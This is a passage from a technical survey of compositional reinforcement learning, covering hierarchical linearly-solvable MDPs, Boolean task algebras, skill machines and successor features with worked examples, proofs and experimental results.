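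In practice, Saxe and colleagues compute w with a pseudoinverse and set its negative entries to zero, which can change the task. Suppose the library contains "exit left" and "either exit", and the new task is "exit right". The exact weights are −1 and 1, because subtracting the first solution from the second gives the solution for the right exit. Replacing −1 with zero leaves only the solution for "either exit", so the agent may take the left exit.

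### Stacking the modules

To handle larger problems, Saxe and colleagues stack one module on another. The designer adds a few subtask states to the lower level, for instance one in each part of a building, and gives ordinary states some passive probability of entering nearby subtask states. Entering a subtask state activates the upper level, a smaller LMDP whose states are the lower level's subtask states. This takes no time and does not move the agent.

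The upper level gets its passive dynamics from the lower level. Let B contain the passive probability of entering each subtask state from each interior state. The probabilities of moving between subtask states are then proportional to

Bᵀ(I − P_NN)⁻¹B

In this product, Bᵀ starts a random walk near one subtask state, the inverse gives the expected number of visits to each interior state, and B ends the walk in the next subtask state. A similar product gives the probability of reaching a true boundary state first. The upper level's transitions therefore reflect the walls and distances in the lower level.

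After solving the upper level, the method sets the rewards for the lower level's subtask states in proportion to u*(·|x) − p(·|x), so a state's reward is positive if the upper-level controller makes it more likely than it would be by chance. The lower level then fits new weights w to these rewards, and several weights are usually nonzero at once. In one demonstration, two rooms were equally far from the goal, and both received rewards.

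The reward rule is a heuristic. It makes reward proportional to the difference between u* and p, but in an optimal LMDP controller, desirability is proportional to the ratio u*/p. Suppose the controller doubles the probability of two subtask states, one from 0.4 to 0.8 and the other from 0.01 to 0.02. The states are equally desirable, but the first gets a reward 40 times as large. So the stack need not be optimal, even if every module solves its own problem exactly.

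The hierarchy makes it faster to solve many tasks. Suppose there are N states in a ring and a separate task for reaching each one. Solving the linear equation by repeated substitution spreads information about the goal by one state per iteration, so each task takes on the order of N iterations, and all of them together take on the order of N². Placing a subtask state every M = log N states, and repeating this at each higher level until only a few states remain, means each task only has to cover the distance to the next subtask state. The total then falls to the order of N log N. With N = 65,536 and M = 16, there are four levels, and the formula in the preprint gives about 1.2 million iterations, compared with about 2.1 billion for the flat method. The number of nonzero values to store also falls from the order of N² to N log N. This calculation assumes that the upper levels already choose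 the right subtasks. It also applies only when there are many tasks, since a flat method can solve a single one in about N iterations.

The experiments were small. In a grid of four rooms with six subtask states, an agent with the hierarchy got close to the goal from the start of training, but Saxe and colleagues had solved its upper level beforehand. In a second test, a robot in an office building had to find the nearest charging station when two of the rooms contained one. The robot already had a policy for reaching each room. The comparison agent used options, which are subtask policies that run one at a time until they finish. It had to learn which option to choose in each state by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each choice from experience. Over 20 runs, with trajectories capped at 500 steps, the multitask agent clearly performed better at the start. The task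 suited this agent because its upper level can represent "the nearer of the two" as a blend of existing tasks, while the options agent has to learn the right choice for each state.

### Subtasks as single steps

*Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson and Gómez, 2016) combines LMDPs with MAXQ, a more conventional hierarchy that Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2000. In MAXQ, each subtask has its own value function and is a single action in its parent task, with a reward equal to that value. In the LMDP version, the parent's passive dynamics include a jump to the state where the subtask ends. Superposition has a smaller role than in the stacked modules. If a subtask can end in several states, Jonsson and Gómez solve one version for each end state and average the desirabilities.

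The agent learns every task in the hierarchy with Z-learning, a method that Todorov introduced along with LMDPs. After a passive transition from x to x', it updates its estimate of z by

z(x) ← (1 − α) z(x) + α exp(−q(x)) z(x')

where α is a learning rate. On average, the last term moves the estimate towards the solution of the linear Bellman equation. Random walks take a long time to find a goal, so Jonsson and Gómez sample transitions from the current best controller u instead and multiply the last term by p(x'|x)/u(x'|x) to correct for this. A single transition can then update the estimates of several subtasks, whichever one the agent was carrying out.

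One test of the method was a task in which a taxi has to fetch and deliver a passenger. On the navigation subtasks, which had 625 states each, Z-learning with shared transitions learned fastest. Even without sharing, Z-learning did better than Q-learning when both used the correction. The advantage was smaller on the top-level task, which had 3,125 states. The other test was an automated vehicle carrying parts around a warehouse, with about 75,000 states. Z-learning settled on a policy sooner than Q-learning did, but the policy was suboptimal.

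The hierarchy is an approximation, partly because the top-level value includes the KL costs of all the subtasks. Lowering the temperature makes these costs matter less, but it also makes the desirabilities extremely small. On a 50×50 grid, Jonsson and Gómez needed a convergence threshold of about 10⁻³⁰⁰, close to the smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent at full accuracy.

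A more basic limitation of MAXQ is that it aims for recursive optimality, in which each policy is the best for its own subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Suppose the subtask is to leave a room that has two doors. One door is 3 steps away, and the goal is 20 steps beyond it. The other is 5 steps away, and the goal is 4 steps beyond it. The best policy for leaving the room uses the nearer door, so the whole trip takes 23 steps instead of 9.

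### A partition that keeps the optimum

The agent would choose the right door in the subtask if the final costs included the cost of the rest of the trip. Infante, Jonsson and Gómez (2022) build their hierarchy around this idea in *Globally Optimal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Processes*. They divide the states into blocks, such as rooms. The exits of a block are the states outside it that the agent can reach from inside in one step. If the final cost at every exit equals the true cost-to-go from there, solving the block on its own gives the true values inside it, because the states inside have the same Bellman equations as in the full problem.

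The difficulty is that these costs are unknown at first. The value of an exit depends on the blocks beyond it, and their values may depend on the first block in turn. In general, one would have to solve every block again each time the estimates changed. Superposition makes this unnecessary. For each exit k of a block, Infante and colleagues solve one base task, with desirability 1 at that exit and 0 at the others. Whatever the exits turn out to be worth, the desirability inside the block is

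z(x) = Σ z(exit k) z_k(x)

The exits of one block are mostly interior states of another, so the same formula applies to them. Applying it to every exit gives the linear system z_E = G z_E, where the entries of G come from the base tasks and the true terminal states keep their given values. Solving this system gives the value of every exit, and the formula then gives the value of every other state.

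The two-cell corridor with step cost log 1.5 can serve as a block. Its base task for the left exit has z = 3/8 and 1/8 in the two cells, and the one for the right exit has 1/8 and 3/8. Join two such corridors end to end and number the cells 1 to 4. The right end has z = 1 and the left end has z = 0. Cell 3 is now an exit of the first block, and cell 2 is an exit of the second, so

z₂ = (3/8) z₃ and z₃ = (3/8) z₂ + 1/8

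The solution is z₂ = 3/55 and z₃ = 8/55, and the base tasks then give z₁ = 1/55 and z₄ = 21/55. These four values satisfy the linear Bellman equation of the joined corridor exactly.

The usual formula, u* = pz/G[z], gives the controller from z. This controller never selects a subtask, so the hierarchy does not restrict it, and it is optimal for the original LMDP. The proof requires that the blocks cover every state without overlap, that each block's exits include every outside state reachable from it in one step, and that every interior state has a positive cost.

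Blocks with the same layout can share their base tasks. In Infante and colleagues' main example, each room has 5×5 cells and up to four doors, and one room also contains the goal, so five base tasks with 25 values each are enough for any number of rooms.

| Rooms | States | Exit states | Values to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 100 | 9 | 134 |
| 3×3 | 225 | 25 | 150 |
| 10×10 | 2,500 | 361 | 486 |

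The hierarchy needs more storage than the plain solution for four rooms, but for a hundred rooms it needs about a fifth as many values, and one round of iteration takes 2,305 operations instead of 10,000.

If a room lacks one of the doors, Infante and colleagues still use the shared solution but set the desirability of that exit to 0, so the controller never tries to use it. This is exact if the random walk in that room keeps the usual probability of going through the missing door and the controller incurs a cost for avoiding it. If the walk spreads that probability over the other moves instead, the shared solution overstates the cost. With four equally likely moves, the excess is log(4/3), or about 0.29, for each visit to the cell where the door would be.

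Infante and colleagues also ran a learning version on grids of up to 8×8 rooms and on taxi problems with 408 and 1,608 states. It learned faster than both Z-learning without a hierarchy and Q-learning with options. The options learner was slower because its options were still improving while it learned to choose between them. Its early estimates were based on poorly executed options and took a long time to correct. The comparison measured errors only at exit states.

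### Tasks that never end

Superposition needs a boundary, which problems with a long-run average cost lack. Dividing the states into blocks creates boundaries inside the problem. Infante, Jonsson and Gómez (2024), in *Hierarchical Average-Reward Linearly-solvable Markov Decision Processes*, use the fact that the eigenvalue equation for average cost c is the ordinary linear Bellman equation with state cost q − c. If c is known, the partition method works as before.

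Since c is unknown, the algorithm guesses exp(−c), fixes the desirability of one reference state at 1, and solves the base tasks and the exits for that guess. It then checks the Bellman equation at the reference state to determine whether the guess is too high or too low. Each check halves the remaining interval, so 20 rounds locate exp(−c) to within one part in a million. Infante and colleagues prove that this search converges to the optimal solution.

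However, each new guess changes the state cost of every base task, so the algorithm has to solve them all again, which makes the base tasks less reusable than in problems that end. A second version learns the average cost, the base tasks and the exit values together from experience. Infante and colleagues had no convergence proof for it, but it learned up to several orders of magnitude faster than the version without a hierarchy. On the taxi problem, its error rose before falling to zero, probably because the estimate of the average cost kept fluctuating.

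*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) applies a related decomposition to ordinary MDPs. For each block, it compares the best average reward from staying inside with the best from leaving. Blocks where staying is strictly better are treated as separate problems, and the rest of the solution builds on them.

### Ordinary actions and logical tasks

When an agent in a random environment can only choose actions, one base task per exit is no longer enough. Suppose one policy has a discounted probability of 0.9 of ending at exit A, and another has the same probability of ending at exit B. A third takes a slippery shortcut that reaches each exit with a discounted probability of 0.49. If both exits are worth 1, the third policy is best, with a value of 0.98. But it is not optimal for reaching A alone or B alone, so a library of single-exit solutions would not contain it.

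Kuric, Infante and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks*, therefore use a larger library, called a convex coverage set, which contains enough policies to act optimally for every possible set of exit values. For each policy π, the agent stores the successor features ψ^π, which here are simply the discounted probabilities of ending at each exit. Given exit values w_k, the optimal value of a state is

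V(x) = max over a and π of Σ w_k ψ_k^π(x,a)

The maximum returns, but only over the actions and the stored policies. As in the partition method, applying the formula at the exits gives a smaller problem that links them.

Kuric and colleagues use this for tasks with several stages, such as "get coffee and mail in any order, then go to an office". They describe each task with a finite state automaton, a diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. The automaton for this example has four unfinished stages, and the office environment has six locations where the agent can get coffee, collect mail or reach an office. Planning the whole task therefore takes only 24 values, one for each combination of stage and location. When given a new automaton, the agent can plan for it without further learning. Kuric and colleagues prove that the result is globally optimal even in a random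 environment, as long as the stored set is complete.

*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* reports that computing convex coverage sets, which contain an optimal policy for every linear weighting of the rewards, does not scale to complex domains. It replaces them with a basis for the Option Keyboard, where a learned policy chooses how to combine the stored policies from moment to moment. *Goal Kernel Planning* (2020) keeps a linearly solvable planner for logical tasks by adding a list of true-or-false facts about the agent's history to the state.

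### Where the subtasks come from

All the LMDP methods need the passive dynamics p. Solving the linear equations directly requires p and q for every state. Z-learning learns the costs from experience, but its correction still uses p(x'|x) for each transition it samples. Infante and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because p usually has a simple form, such as a random walk.

Choosing the subtasks takes more judgment. Saxe and colleagues place the subtask states by hand, and Infante and colleagues assume the designer supplies the partition and knows which blocks are equivalent. A poor partition can cancel most of the savings. If the 10×10 rooms had no walls between them, every cell at the edge of a neighboring block would be an exit. The 2,500 states would have 1,477 exits instead of 361, and a typical block would need 20 base tasks instead of about five.

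Earle, Saxe and Rosman (2017), in *Hierarchical Subtask Discovery With Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, derive the subtasks from the tasks the agent will face. They collect the desirability functions of those tasks in a matrix Z and look for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

Z ≈ DW

The k columns of D are the subtasks, and W contains the weights for rebuilding each original task from them. Prohibiting negative entries avoids the problem with Todorov's SVD basis. The factorization is still an approximation, so a controller built from D is generally not exactly optimal.

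This method finds whole regions, whereas earlier discovery methods typically pick out doorways, which many paths pass through. In a domain of sixteen nested rooms, a factorization with k = 16 produced one subtask per room, and factorizing the next level with k = 4 grouped the rooms into quadrants. In a taxi domain with 125 states and k = 5, four subtasks corresponded to the passenger being at each of the four stops and the fifth to the passenger being in the taxi. Earle and colleagues also recovered the doorways by looking for states where the weights change sharply from one neighbor to the next. These states are natural borders for a partition, although the 2017 paper does not use them that way.

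The designer still sets k and a parameter that controls how often the agent consults the upper level. Earle and colleagues suggest choosing the value of k beyond which the fit improves much more slowly, which was 5 in the taxi domain. The subtasks also depend on the sample of tasks in Z, so a different sample from the same environment can give a different hierarchy. Factorizing Z requires first solving all of those tasks over the full state space, since its columns are the solutions.

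## Either-goal and Boolean combinations of soft Q-functions

In a deterministic environment, choosing an action is the same as choosing the next state, so Todorov's superposition theorem should also apply to soft Q-functions, which agents can learn from experience without a model. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues proved this in the workshop paper *Will it Blend?* (2018) and published a full version as *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

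### The log-sum-exp rule

The component tasks share their states, actions, reference policy and deterministic transitions. They also share an absorbing set, the states where an episode ends. There is no discounting, and the rewards r_k differ only on the absorbing set. Take non-negative weights w_k that sum to one, and a new task whose final reward is

r = τ log Σ w_k exp(r_k/τ)

Then the optimal soft Q-function of the new task is

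Q(s,a) = τ log Σ w_k exp(Q_k(s,a)/τ)

The formula for r is a smoothed maximum, so this is an either-goal composition, like Todorov's.

The proof also carries over, with Z(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) replacing the desirability. Transitions are deterministic, so the soft Bellman equation is linear in Z, and the weighted sum Σ w_k Z_k solves it and has the required values on the absorbing set. Van Niekerk and colleagues also show that the optimality equation has only one bounded solution, so the sum must be the optimum.

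If the next state is random, the equation is no longer linear and the rule can fail. Suppose τ = 1 and an action ends the episode in state A or state B with probability 1/2 each. The first task has a reward of 0 at A and −4 at B, and the second task reverses these rewards. With equal weights, the final reward of the combined task is log(½ + ½e⁻⁴) = −0.67 in both states, so the action is worth −0.67. But its value in each component task is −2, so the formula also gives −2. An agent that relied on the formula would wrongly choose a guaranteed reward of −1 over this action.

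The formula may undervalue options with random outcomes but never overvalues them. The smoothed maximum is convex, so applying it to averages never gives more than averaging its results. The proof applies this inequality at each step, working backwards from the end of the episode. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds for composed tasks in which the exact rule fails, and in its experiments the bounds were tighter when the dynamics were nearly deterministic.

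### Zero temperature

As τ goes to zero, the KL penalty disappears and the rule becomes an ordinary maximum:

Q(s,a) = max over k of Q_k(s,a)

As τ approaches zero, positive weights also stop having any effect. A weight w_k changes the value of component k by τ log w_k, so a weight of 0.1 subtracts 2.3 at τ = 1 but only 0.023 at τ = 0.01. Van Niekerk and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since an agent can use weights to blend tasks smoothly only if its behavior is somewhat random. At zero temperature, a designer who prefers one goal can still add a constant to that goal's final reward, which adds the same constant to its Q-function.

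The maximum has a simple explanation. In a deterministic environment every plan ends in one known state, so the best plan for "either goal" is the better of the best plans for each. Unlike the log-sum-exp, the maximum is also compatible with discounting, because max(γa, γb) = γ max(a, b). It still fails under randomness, as with the bus that stops at a random café. (For arbitrary policies in any environment, acting on the maximum of their Q-values gives an improvement, known as generalized policy improvement. Here it gives the optimum.)

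Van Niekerk and colleagues tested both rules in a small video game. The agent moves around a grid that contains six objects, one for each combination of two shapes (square and circle) and three colors (blue, beige and purple). Each step gives a reward of -0.1, and collecting a correct object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent's only input is an 84×84 color image. The team trained a separate neural network on each base task with deep Q-learning, then combined the networks' outputs without further training.

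For "purple or blue", the agent took the maximum of two networks' outputs and went to the nearest object of either color. Van Niekerk and colleagues found it difficult to train a single network to do this directly. With a high temperature the policy was too random, and with a low one it tended to pursue only one kind of object. For the weighted rule, they combined "purple circle" and "beige square" at τ = 1 and varied the weights in steps of 0.05, which changed how often the agent collected each object. When they took the maximum over all three colors and let the episode continue after each pick-up, the agent collected all the objects.

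These base tasks did not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because each ended only when the agent collected an object that was correct for that task. This matters little when the Q-functions are combined by taking their maximum and the goals have equal rewards. If the best route to a purple object crosses a blue one, the blue object is nearer, so the Q-function for blue objects already has the higher value.

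### A Boolean algebra of tasks

An ordinary Q-function contains the value of the best reachable end state, which is enough for an either-goal combination but not for a task that requires both goals at once. Suppose the agent must find an object that is both blue and square, and a blue circle is nearby while a blue square is farther away. The Q-function for "blue" then reflects the walk to the circle and has no information about the square. Van Niekerk and colleagues averaged Q-functions for such tasks, which gives only an approximate solution.

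In *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) solve this by learning the value of every goal separately. Their extended Q-function Q̄(s,g,a) is the value of taking action a in state s when the agent intends to end at goal g. The rewards are the same as in the task, except that ending at any goal other than g incurs a penalty so large that doing so is never worthwhile. The maximum of Q̄ over all goals is the ordinary Q-function.

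The tasks differ only in their final rewards and the transitions are deterministic, so the best route to a given goal is the same in every task. For any goal g that the agent can reach, the extended Q-function of task M is therefore

Q̄_M(s,g,a) = G(s,g,a) + r_M(g)

where G is the reward collected on the way and r_M(g) is the final reward. The logical operations follow from this:

- M₁ or M₂: max(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)
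- M₁ and M₂: min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)
- not M: Q̄_U + Q̄_∅ − Q̄_M

The universal task U has the high final reward at every goal, and the empty task ∅ has the low final reward at every goal. The rule for "and" is exact because G is the same in both tasks, so min(G + r₁, G + r₂) = G + min(r₁, r₂). The proofs of the other two rules are equally short.

The rules hold for any final rewards, but the tasks obey all the laws of Boolean logic only if there are two possible final rewards. With more than two, "M and not M" need not be the empty task. The tasks still form a lattice under "and" and "or", which is a weaker structure that doesn't require a "not" operation. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman develop a more general account based on lattices in *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*.

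This "and" is exact partly because it means something narrower than adding up rewards. In the café example, suppose a score of 7 is good enough. Then cafés A and C have good coffee, B and C are quiet, and only C is in both sets. An agent with extended Q-functions can go straight to C, because it learned the way there even though A is better for coffee and B for quiet. But the two sets no longer contain the scores, so the agent can't use them to find the café with the highest total.

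### Sixteen tasks from two

Nangue Tasse and colleagues use as their main example a grid with four rooms and a goal at the center of each. An episode ends when the agent chooses to stay at a goal. The two base tasks are "top", where the agent should stay at the goal in either upper room, and "left", where it should stay at the goal in either room on the left.

Suppose the agent is in the bottom-right room, each step gives a reward of −0.1, and the final reward is 2 for an accepted room and −0.1 for any other. The table shows the value of ending in each room under the two base tasks and four combinations.

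| Final room | Steps away | Top | Left | Top or left | Top and left | Exactly one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left | 16 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Top-right | 8 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Bottom-left | 10 | −1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Bottom-right | 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 |

The agent goes to the room with the highest value in the column. For "top and left", this is the top-left room, although the policy for "top" would take the agent to the top-right and the policy for "left" would take it to the bottom-left. For "neither", it is the bottom-right room, which neither base task rewards.

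Two base tasks are enough here because they give each of the four rooms a different label: top-left is (yes, yes), top-right is (yes, no), and so on. A Boolean expression can pick out any one room, and joining such expressions with "or" gives any set of rooms. There are 2⁴ = 16 sets, including the empty one. In general, K base tasks can distinguish up to 2^K goals, which gives up to 2^(2^K) tasks, so n goals need about log₂ n base tasks.

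With "or" alone, K tasks give at most 2^K − 1 combinations, and covering every set of n goals takes n base tasks. In a version of the four rooms with 40 goals, Nangue Tasse and colleagues report needing seven base tasks instead of 40, although six would be enough to give each goal a different label. An extended Q-function takes more experience to learn than an ordinary one, but in their tests the difference was a constant factor.

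The experiments also used the object-collection game, this time with a separate pick-up action. An agent that had learned the base tasks "blue" and "square" could immediately collect a blue or square object, a blue square, or an object with exactly one of the two properties. Further experiments relaxed the assumptions by allowing denser rewards, different end states for different tasks, and a chance of slipping in the wrong direction. In the four rooms, the combined policies were still optimal or nearly optimal in most cases.

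The operators "and" and "not" apply to the state where the episode ends. "Blue and square" means one object with both properties, not a blue object followed by a square one. An agent with the task "not top-right" will not choose to stop in the top-right room, but it may walk through it. If no goal satisfies an expression, as with "top and not top", the agent stops at the nearest goal because each further step adds a penalty.

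### Two value functions are enough

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that even the log₂ n base tasks are unnecessary. With two possible final rewards, r_M(g) equals either the universal task's reward or the empty task's. It follows that

Q̄_M(s,g,a) = Q̄_U(s,g,a) if M accepts g, and Q̄_∅(s,g,a) otherwise

In the four-room table, each row contains only two different numbers, one for when the task accepts the room and one for when it doesn't. Each column uses one of these two numbers for each room. The agent can therefore combine the sets of goals, using union for "or", intersection for "and" and complement for "not", and then copy the matching values. It doesn't need to take the maximum or minimum of two learned functions.

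Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof credit the original team with noticing this collapse in 2022, and they supply the formal result and the new method. Any two tasks can replace U and ∅, as long as every goal is accepted by exactly one of them. One extended Q-function would be enough if the designer knew the two final rewards and which goals are reachable, because Q̄_U and Q̄_∅ differ by the same constant at every reachable goal.

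In their experiments on grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, both this goal-set method and the original one reached optimal returns with enough training. The goal-set method did so sooner, even though the original method used more training in total. This is probably because the maximum and minimum of two inaccurate functions can mix pieces of both, while the goal-set method takes all the values for a goal from one function.

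In the object-collection game, the original method needed fewer training steps per network, but it trained four networks instead of two and needed more steps in total. The final returns were similar, so the extra base tasks did not make the agent better.

The Boolean rules are still exact, but the collapse changes what their success means. The count of 2^(2^K) tasks is relative to the number of base tasks, but learning even one extended Q-function requires learning a route to every goal, which takes more training as the number of goals grows. An agent that can reach each of 40 goals and knows the value of each route can go to the best goal in any of the 2⁴⁰ subsets, about a trillion. The algebra is a convenient way to choose among these subsets, but the agent learned all the skills beforehand.

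Base tasks can still be useful when nobody has listed which goals are blue. An agent that trains on "blue" learns which goals are blue from the rewards, whereas the goal-set method needs the list. But an agent using the goal-set method could make the list by observing the final reward at each goal once, which takes much less experience than learning another value function.

### Random transitions

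The collapse depends on the route to each goal being the same in every task, which it may not be if transitions are random. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct a problem with n goals, a single starting state and one action for every non-empty set of goals. The action for a set S ends the episode at a goal chosen uniformly at random from S and carries a penalty of 0.5/|S|², where |S| is the size of S. Reaching an accepted goal gives a reward of 1.

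An agent can go straight to goal A, go straight to goal B, or leave the choice to chance. Going straight to either goal subtracts 0.5 from the return, while chance subtracts 0.125. If only A is acceptable, going straight there is worth 0.5 and chance is worth 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. If either goal is acceptable, chance is worth 0.875 and is the best action. The Boolean rule does not select it because, whichever goal the agent intends to reach, chance risks the large penalty for ending at the other one. Both extended Q-functions therefore give chance a very low value, and the combined agent goes straight to one goal and gets 0.5.

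In the general case, the best action for each set of accepted goals draws from exactly that set. An action that draws from a larger set includes unacceptable goals, and one that draws from a smaller set incurs a larger penalty for no benefit. With n goals, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets therefore has a different optimal action, which means 65,535 actions for 16 goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that a method that takes a maximum, or any weighted average, over the Q-functions of a small set of policies cannot always be optimal.

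This counterexample is a more extreme version of the slippery shortcut that led Kuric and colleagues to store a convex coverage set instead of one policy per exit, and it shows that such a set can be exponentially large. LMDPs avoid this because their controllers can change the odds of each transition. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof mention Infante and colleagues' partition method as an exception. The counterexample is a worst case and does not show how much a typical robot or game would lose. It has as many actions as goal sets, so the problem itself is exponentially large.

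To measure the loss in a less contrived setting, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof added slipping to their grids, so that with probability p a move goes in one of the three unintended directions. They retrained all the value functions for each p from 0 to 0.5 and, with 16 goals, tested 682 goal sets. Both methods were close to the optimum at low slip probabilities, which agrees with the 2020 results. At high slip probabilities both fell short, and the original method did worse.

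The difference was largest for expressions with many negations. At p = 0.5, the original method's average return was 0.20 below that of the goal-set method when fewer than a fifth of the terms had a "not". When more than four fifths did, the gap was 2.34, which is more than the reward of 2 for reaching a goal. These two groups are small, but the larger groups between them follow the same trend, with gaps of 0.51, 0.85 and 1.34. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that negation accumulates errors because it combines three learned functions, while a maximum or minimum selects one of its inputs. In the object-collection game, where only one of the five tasks contained a negation, slipping affected both methods equally.

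### Deciding when to learn

The Boolean rules require a description of the new task in terms of old ones. In *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2022), the agent finds this description itself. It works out which goals the new task rewards and looks for a Boolean expression of its stored skills that matches. If it finds an exact match, it uses the combined policy immediately. Otherwise, it learns a new extended Q-function, using the closest combination to speed up training, and adds the result to its stored skills.

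Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with n goals, and so 2ⁿ possible tasks, the library eventually holds between log₂ n and n skills. They tested the method in the four-rooms environment with 40 goals. Given the later result, two skills could be enough in a deterministic environment, as long as the agent can tell which goals each task rewards.

The 2022 paper also extends the framework to random transitions and bounds how much worse than optimal a transferred policy can be. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof point out that this guarantees only approximate performance. Their counterexample shows that exact optimality can't be guaranteed in general for this kind of composition, so approximate bounds are the most one can expect without further restrictions on the environment.

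### Skill machines

Many instructions concern the whole course of events, not just the end, for example "deliver coffee to the office without breaking any decorations". Linear temporal logic expresses such instructions precisely by adding operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to the Boolean ones. In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) chain Boolean skills together to carry out these instructions.

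The method translates the instruction into a reward machine, a diagram of stages like the automata of Kuric and colleagues, with a reward of 1 for completing the task. Planning on this small diagram gives a value for each transition between stages. In each stage, the agent uses a Boolean combination of stored skills to aim for the transition with the highest value and avoid those with zero value, after which it could no longer succeed.

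The Boolean rules apply only to end states, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues handle things to avoid along the way by adding a record of broken constraints to the state. For a robot that must reach a button without entering a blue region, reaching the button after entering one and reaching it without entering one are now different goals. Only the second satisfies "button and not blue", so the robot must stay out of blue regions to succeed. The designer must choose which constraints to record before training the skills, and each one can double the number of goals.

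Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the resulting agent always completes the task if the environment is deterministic, the skills are optimal, and every combination of conditions in the diagram is achievable from every state. The agent may not take the shortest route because, as in MAXQ, it chooses the best way to finish each stage without considering the next.

The reachability condition matters in practice. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues turned one of the coffee locations in their simulated office into a trap, the agent walked into it whenever it was the nearest one, and never delivered the coffee. In a second task, the planner chose a condition that no state could satisfy, and the agent failed every time. Further learning in the environment corrected both problems.

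In the ordinary office, the skill machines performed nearly optimally on four tasks without further training, while plain Q-learning never learned the longest task. In a version of the object-collection game where new objects keep appearing, their average returns were also close to optimal. But on the two tasks with the hardest constraints, small errors in the learned skills sometimes added up to a failure. The guarantee does not cover such cases because the learned skills are not exact.

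The last test used Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous movement. A simulated robot with distance sensors had to visit buttons, cylinders and blue regions in various orders, sometimes while avoiding the blue regions. Nangue Tasse and colleagues show example paths for six tasks, but this qualitative demonstration doesn't establish how often the robot breaks a constraint. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof later measured success rates on six such tasks over 500 episodes each. The goal-set method did about as well as the original skill machines and combined the skills faster. It didn't reduce training, because the original skill machines already learned only two value functions.

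Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, handle "avoid" differently. They also split a temporal-logic task into stages, but train one policy that takes what to reach and what to avoid as inputs. A second value function estimates the worst violation along the path, and they impose a hard constraint on that estimate during training instead of trading it off against progress.

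## Successor features and generalized policy improvement

Most of the exact rules so far let tasks differ only in the reward at the end. Another approach lets rewards differ at every step. It also works with random transitions and discounting, and needs no KL penalty, but it guarantees only that the new policy does at least as well as every stored one, not that it is optimal. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) combines a quick way to score old policies on a new task with a rule for using those scores to choose actions.

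### Scoring an old policy on a new task

Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of d features of that step:

r(s,a,s') = φ(s,a,s')·w = Σ w_i φ_i(s,a,s')

The features φ record what happened, such as whether the agent picked up an object of a certain type, and the weights w give the value of each feature in a task. All tasks have the same features, dynamics and discount factor γ, and differ only in w. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line is stable but whose prices change, so each new price list corresponds to a new w.

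The successor features of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of the features when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards:

ψ^π(s,a) = E_π[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

Because w is the same at every step, it comes out of the expectation, and the value of π on the new task is

Q_w^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·w

The values of a fixed policy add exactly in any environment, because there is no maximum to prevent it. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a commuter whose route has length 4 and passes a café rated 3 for coffee and 5 for food. With weights of −1.5 for distance, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, the route is worth −3. If the commuter is hungry and the weight for food rises to 1, the route is worth 2.

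Successor features extend Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often a policy will visit each state. They obey a Bellman equation with φ in place of the reward, so any method that learns value functions can learn them. If the agent isn't given the weights w, it can estimate them by regressing observed rewards on the features, which is much easier than learning a new policy.

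Successor features also solve the problem of the bus that stops at random at café A or café B. If the two features are "arrives at A" and "arrives at B", the bus has ψ = (½, ½). A task that gives a reward of 10 at either café has w = (10, 10), so the formula correctly gives the bus a value of 10, whereas taking the larger of the two single-café values gave only 5.

### Acting on the best stored value

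Generalized policy improvement (GPI) turns the scores into a policy. Given stored policies π₁, …, π_n, the agent chooses

π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of Q_w^{π_i}(s,a)

For each possible action, the agent calculates the value of taking it once and then following whichever stored policy is best from there. It takes the action with the highest value and repeats the comparison in the next state. It may therefore follow different stored policies at different times, or take an action that none of them would take.

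To prove that this never does worse than a stored policy, write Q_max(s,a) for the highest of the stored values. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, then acts by GPI in the next state s' and receives Q_max from there. For every i, the value of doing this is

E[ r + γ max_b Q_max(s',b) ] ≥ E[ r + γ Q^{π_i}(s', π_i(s')) ] = Q^{π_i}(s,a)

This value is therefore at least Q_max(s,a). By the same argument, each further step of delay before switching to a stored policy cannot lower the value. In the limit the agent follows GPI forever, so Q^π(s,a) ≥ Q_max(s,a). If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, this lower bound drops by 2ε/(1−γ).

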